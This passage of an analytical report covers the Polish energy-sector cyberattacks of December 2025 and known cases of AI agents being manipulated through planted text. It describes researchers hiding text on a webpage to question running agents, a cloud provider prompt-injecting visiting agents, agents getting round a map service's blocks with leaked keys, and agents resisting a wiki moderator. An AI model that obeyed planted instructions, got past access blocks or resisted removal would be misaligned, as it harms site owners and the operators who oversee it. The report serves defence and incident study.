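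Railways leave such a signal open because a worker who sees an obstacle on the line has to be able to stop every train nearby, and a security check that rejected a genuine warning could lead to deaths. The signal also gives an attacker very little control, since it can stop a train but not send it somewhere else.

### Poland's wind and solar farms

On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and low temperatures, attackers struck at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland. CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report*, written by one of the country's national response teams, gives the official account. Each farm had a firewall that accepted logins from the internet with only a password. The attackers got through it and damaged equipment in the substations that connect the farms to the grid:

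| Equipment | What it does | What the attackers did |
|---|---|---|
| Hitachi controllers | Exchange data and commands with the grid company | Loaded corrupted software, so that they restarted endlessly |
| Mikronika controllers | The same | Ran a command to delete all their files |
| Hitachi protective relays, in two cases | Disconnect faulty equipment | Deleted essential files, so that they shut down |
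| Local control computers | Show staff the state of the substation | Ran a program that destroys data |
| Moxa converters | Connect older equipment to the network | Reset them and gave them unreachable addresses |

In all five cases, the attackers used default accounts or passwords set during installation. Some of the Hitachi controllers could check new software for the maker's signature, but nobody had turned that feature on, and a flaw would have let attackers bypass it.

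The grid company lost contact with the farms and could no longer control them remotely, but the farms kept producing electricity. The attackers did not use the equipment to control the farms' output, though CERT Polska believes they had enough access to disrupt production. It also calculates that losing all 30 farms would not have destabilised the national grid at that time. The damage to the two sets of relays may have been the most dangerous part of the attack, because a substation without working relays may not disconnect a fault.

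The attack therefore sabotaged a communication channel rather than hijacking agents through it. No farm or grid company is known to have acted on a false message.

### From a wind farm to a turbine

Another attack that morning depended much more on a link between sites. It shut down a steam turbine at a plant that heats the homes of 50,000 people, and CERT Polska did not disclose it until August 2026. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* traces the route:

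1. The attackers got through the firewall at a wind farm and logged in to its mobile router. The router connected the farm to the grid company over a private mobile network.
2. They searched that network and found a controller at the heating plant, which still had its default password.
3. They used the controller to reach the plant's internal network and explored it for a week.
4. On 29 December they switched several industrial controllers to "stop" and set a password that prevented staff from restarting them.

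The turbine and a water-treatment system shut down. Staff reset the controllers and reloaded their programs from backups, and no customer lost heat or electricity.

The grid company had tried to limit what a compromised farm could do by requiring that its own commands reach the farm's main controller over a simple serial link, which makes it harder for an attacker to move from the farm into the company's systems. But it had set no rules for the router's administration page, and its private network let any device contact any other. The wind farm's router was in effect a compromised member of a team, and only their passwords protected the other members from it.

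CERT Polska surveyed other organisations and found that this arrangement was common in Poland. It recommends preventing devices on such networks from contacting each other. If a plant can't check how the network is set up, CERT Polska advises trusting the network no more than the internet.

Investigators disagree about who carried out the attacks. CERT Polska found that the attackers' servers and routers largely matched those of a group called Static Tundra. The Hacker News (2026) reported that this group has links to Russia's Federal Security Service. ESET and Dragos instead attributed the attacks, with moderate confidence, to Sandworm, another group linked to Russia. CERT Polska saw some similarities to Sandworm's tools but considered them too general to settle the question.

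### AI agents hijacked through other agents

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no confirmed public case of a criminal or a state hijacking one AI agent through another. The Google repository case and UniPwn were researchers' findings, and most of the other possible cases were demonstrations or did not involve a hijacker.

The closest case in form to such an attack is an experiment on agents that were already running. Between 28 September and 8 October 2026, agents on Tencent's cloud platform made more than 2,600 attempts to extract data from Amap, a map service owned by Alibaba. They were trying to answer harmless questions, such as which entrance to a zoo people most often navigate to. When Amap blocked them, they tried to get round its protections, partly by using access keys that other people had accidentally published.

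*We found a Chinese fleet* (Eicher, Elasky and colleagues, 2026) describes how the researchers made contact with the agents. They published a preliminary report on 4 October, while the agents were still at work. A message then appeared in one of the online drop boxes where the agents stored results, suggesting that they had found the report. The researchers added text to the report that human readers couldn't see but an agent fetching the page would read. This text advertised a service that would pass requests for web data to an agent able to operate a computer. In fact, the researchers ran the service themselves with the help of a Claude agent and used it to ask questions.

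On 7 October the researchers asked one agent which model it was and whether it was in contact with others. It replied only that it was an automated research agent checking a public fact about a map. After the researchers gave it the information it was looking for and asked about its surroundings, it said that it was running in a restricted Tencent environment and reached the internet through a proxy. It refused, for security reasons, to give details of its processes or network settings.

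This exchange shows that outsiders can use planted text to get information out of running agents. It falls well short of a hijacking, because the agent finished its own task and withheld the more sensitive details. Eicher and colleagues also found no evidence that the agents worked together, so there was apparently no team to turn against its operator.

The agents' answers are also weak evidence about who ran them. Some called themselves Claude, which Eicher and colleagues think was probably a mistake. Amir (2026) reports in *'Some agents exhibited unintended web-browsing behavior'* that Tencent admitted it had been testing the agents. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Invisible website text made a rogue AI fleet on Tencent Cloud reach* that the company blamed testing by a third party.

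The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that Alibaba's cloud service sent AI agents prompts asking for local data and their operating instructions. Alibaba Cloud described this as a measure against abuse and said it would stop. This prompt injection came from a service in real use, so it is stronger evidence than a laboratory test. However, the prompts came from a company defending its own systems, not from another agent.

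Defenders may also be able to hijack an attacker's agents. The security company NebuSec built decoy systems to trap ARTEX, an autonomous cyberattack program that the company says state-backed groups now use. NebuSec's *ArtexPot* (2026) reports that six of the decoys gave the researchers full control of the machine running ARTEX in 33 of 36 runs, and a seventh did so in all eight. NebuSec ran ARTEX itself in these tests, so the results do not show that anyone has taken over a real attacker's agent.

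Headlines can blur the difference between hijacked agents and agents that misbehave on their own. *OpenAI Agents Hijack Another Victim Website* (Townsend, 2026) describes agents that made 15,000 to 18,000 edits to a small German wiki over three months and resisted the moderator's attempts to remove them. Here "hijack" refers to what the agents did to the website. They acted autonomously, and no outsider is reported to have steered them.

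Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reports that criminals are developing tools for planting instructions where AI agents will read them. An attacker could use such a tool to gain a first foothold in a team of agents. The report is evidence of intent, but it doesn't show that anyone has used such a tool to pass an instruction from one agent to another.

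### Why so few cases are known

Victims often keep attacks secret. The Maroochy attack is famous because prosecutors had to prove their case in open court. The engineer in charge of the shire's sewage system presented his own analysis only in closed meetings. Twenty years later, *A Review of Cybersecurity Incidents in the Water Sector* (2020) noted that there was still no comprehensive public record of attacks on water systems, and the review itself could cover only attacks that somebody had disclosed.

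Some victims don't know they were attacked. Contractors were working at the Polish heating plant when the turbine stopped, so the plant assumed they had made a mistake and reported the event only for information. CERT Polska treated it as a possible attack because it already knew of other attacks that day. If the plant had been the only target, the shutdown might have been recorded as a contractor's error. Operators of AI agents will probably make the same assumption more often, because agents make so many mistakes on their own. An operator who finds a wrong payment may blame the model and never look for the email that caused it.

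Logs are often missing when investigators need them. In Poland the attackers reset the firewalls and damaged the controller they had used to enter the plant. The plant's staff then reset the industrial controllers, which was the quickest way to restart the turbine but erased the controllers' logs. CERT Polska had to work backwards from the damage for more than three months. It relied partly on the mobile operator's records and on a router whose older software happened to keep its event log after a reset.

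Even a complete log may not show which agent caused which action. In an attack like the one on Google's repository, the log might show only a trusted account posting an ordinary comment, and not the planted text that led to it. When several agents share an account, the log may not show which one posted the comment.

Teams of AI agents are also new. In mid-2026 Reid and colleagues still found few deliberately connected teams outside coding, so criminals have had few targets and little time. They also have easier methods. The heating plant's controller in Poland still accepted its default password, so the attackers did not need to forge a convincing message to it. The lack of confirmed cases is therefore weak evidence of how well agent teams would resist an attacker who targeted their messages.

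CERT Polska concludes that organisations should report unexplained failures as well as confirmed attacks. For a team of AI agents, that would mean reporting an unexplained payment, along with the messages that led to it, before anyone restarts the agents and loses the record.
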